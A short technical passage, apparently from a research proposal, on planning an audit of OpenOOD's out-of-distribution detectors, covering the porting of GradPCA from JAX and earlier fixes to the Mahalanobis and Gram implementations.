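OpenOOD's only gradient-based detector at the time of the 2024 benchmark was GradNorm, so the audit would have to add the others. Seleznova and colleagues released GradPCA in JAX, while OpenOOD uses PyTorch, so someone would need to translate the code and check it against the published results for clean labels.

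The existing detector code also needs checking. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that OpenOOD's Mahalanobis ensemble used features only from the first layer, and that its version of Gram performed poorly. They changed the ensemble to use every layer and rewrote Gram to follow its official code. They also added the noisy label sets, two more architectures and an option to save early and final checkpoints. Their modified code is therefore probably a better base than OpenOOD, but an audit would still have to add the noise-robust learners and most of the gradient-based detectors.
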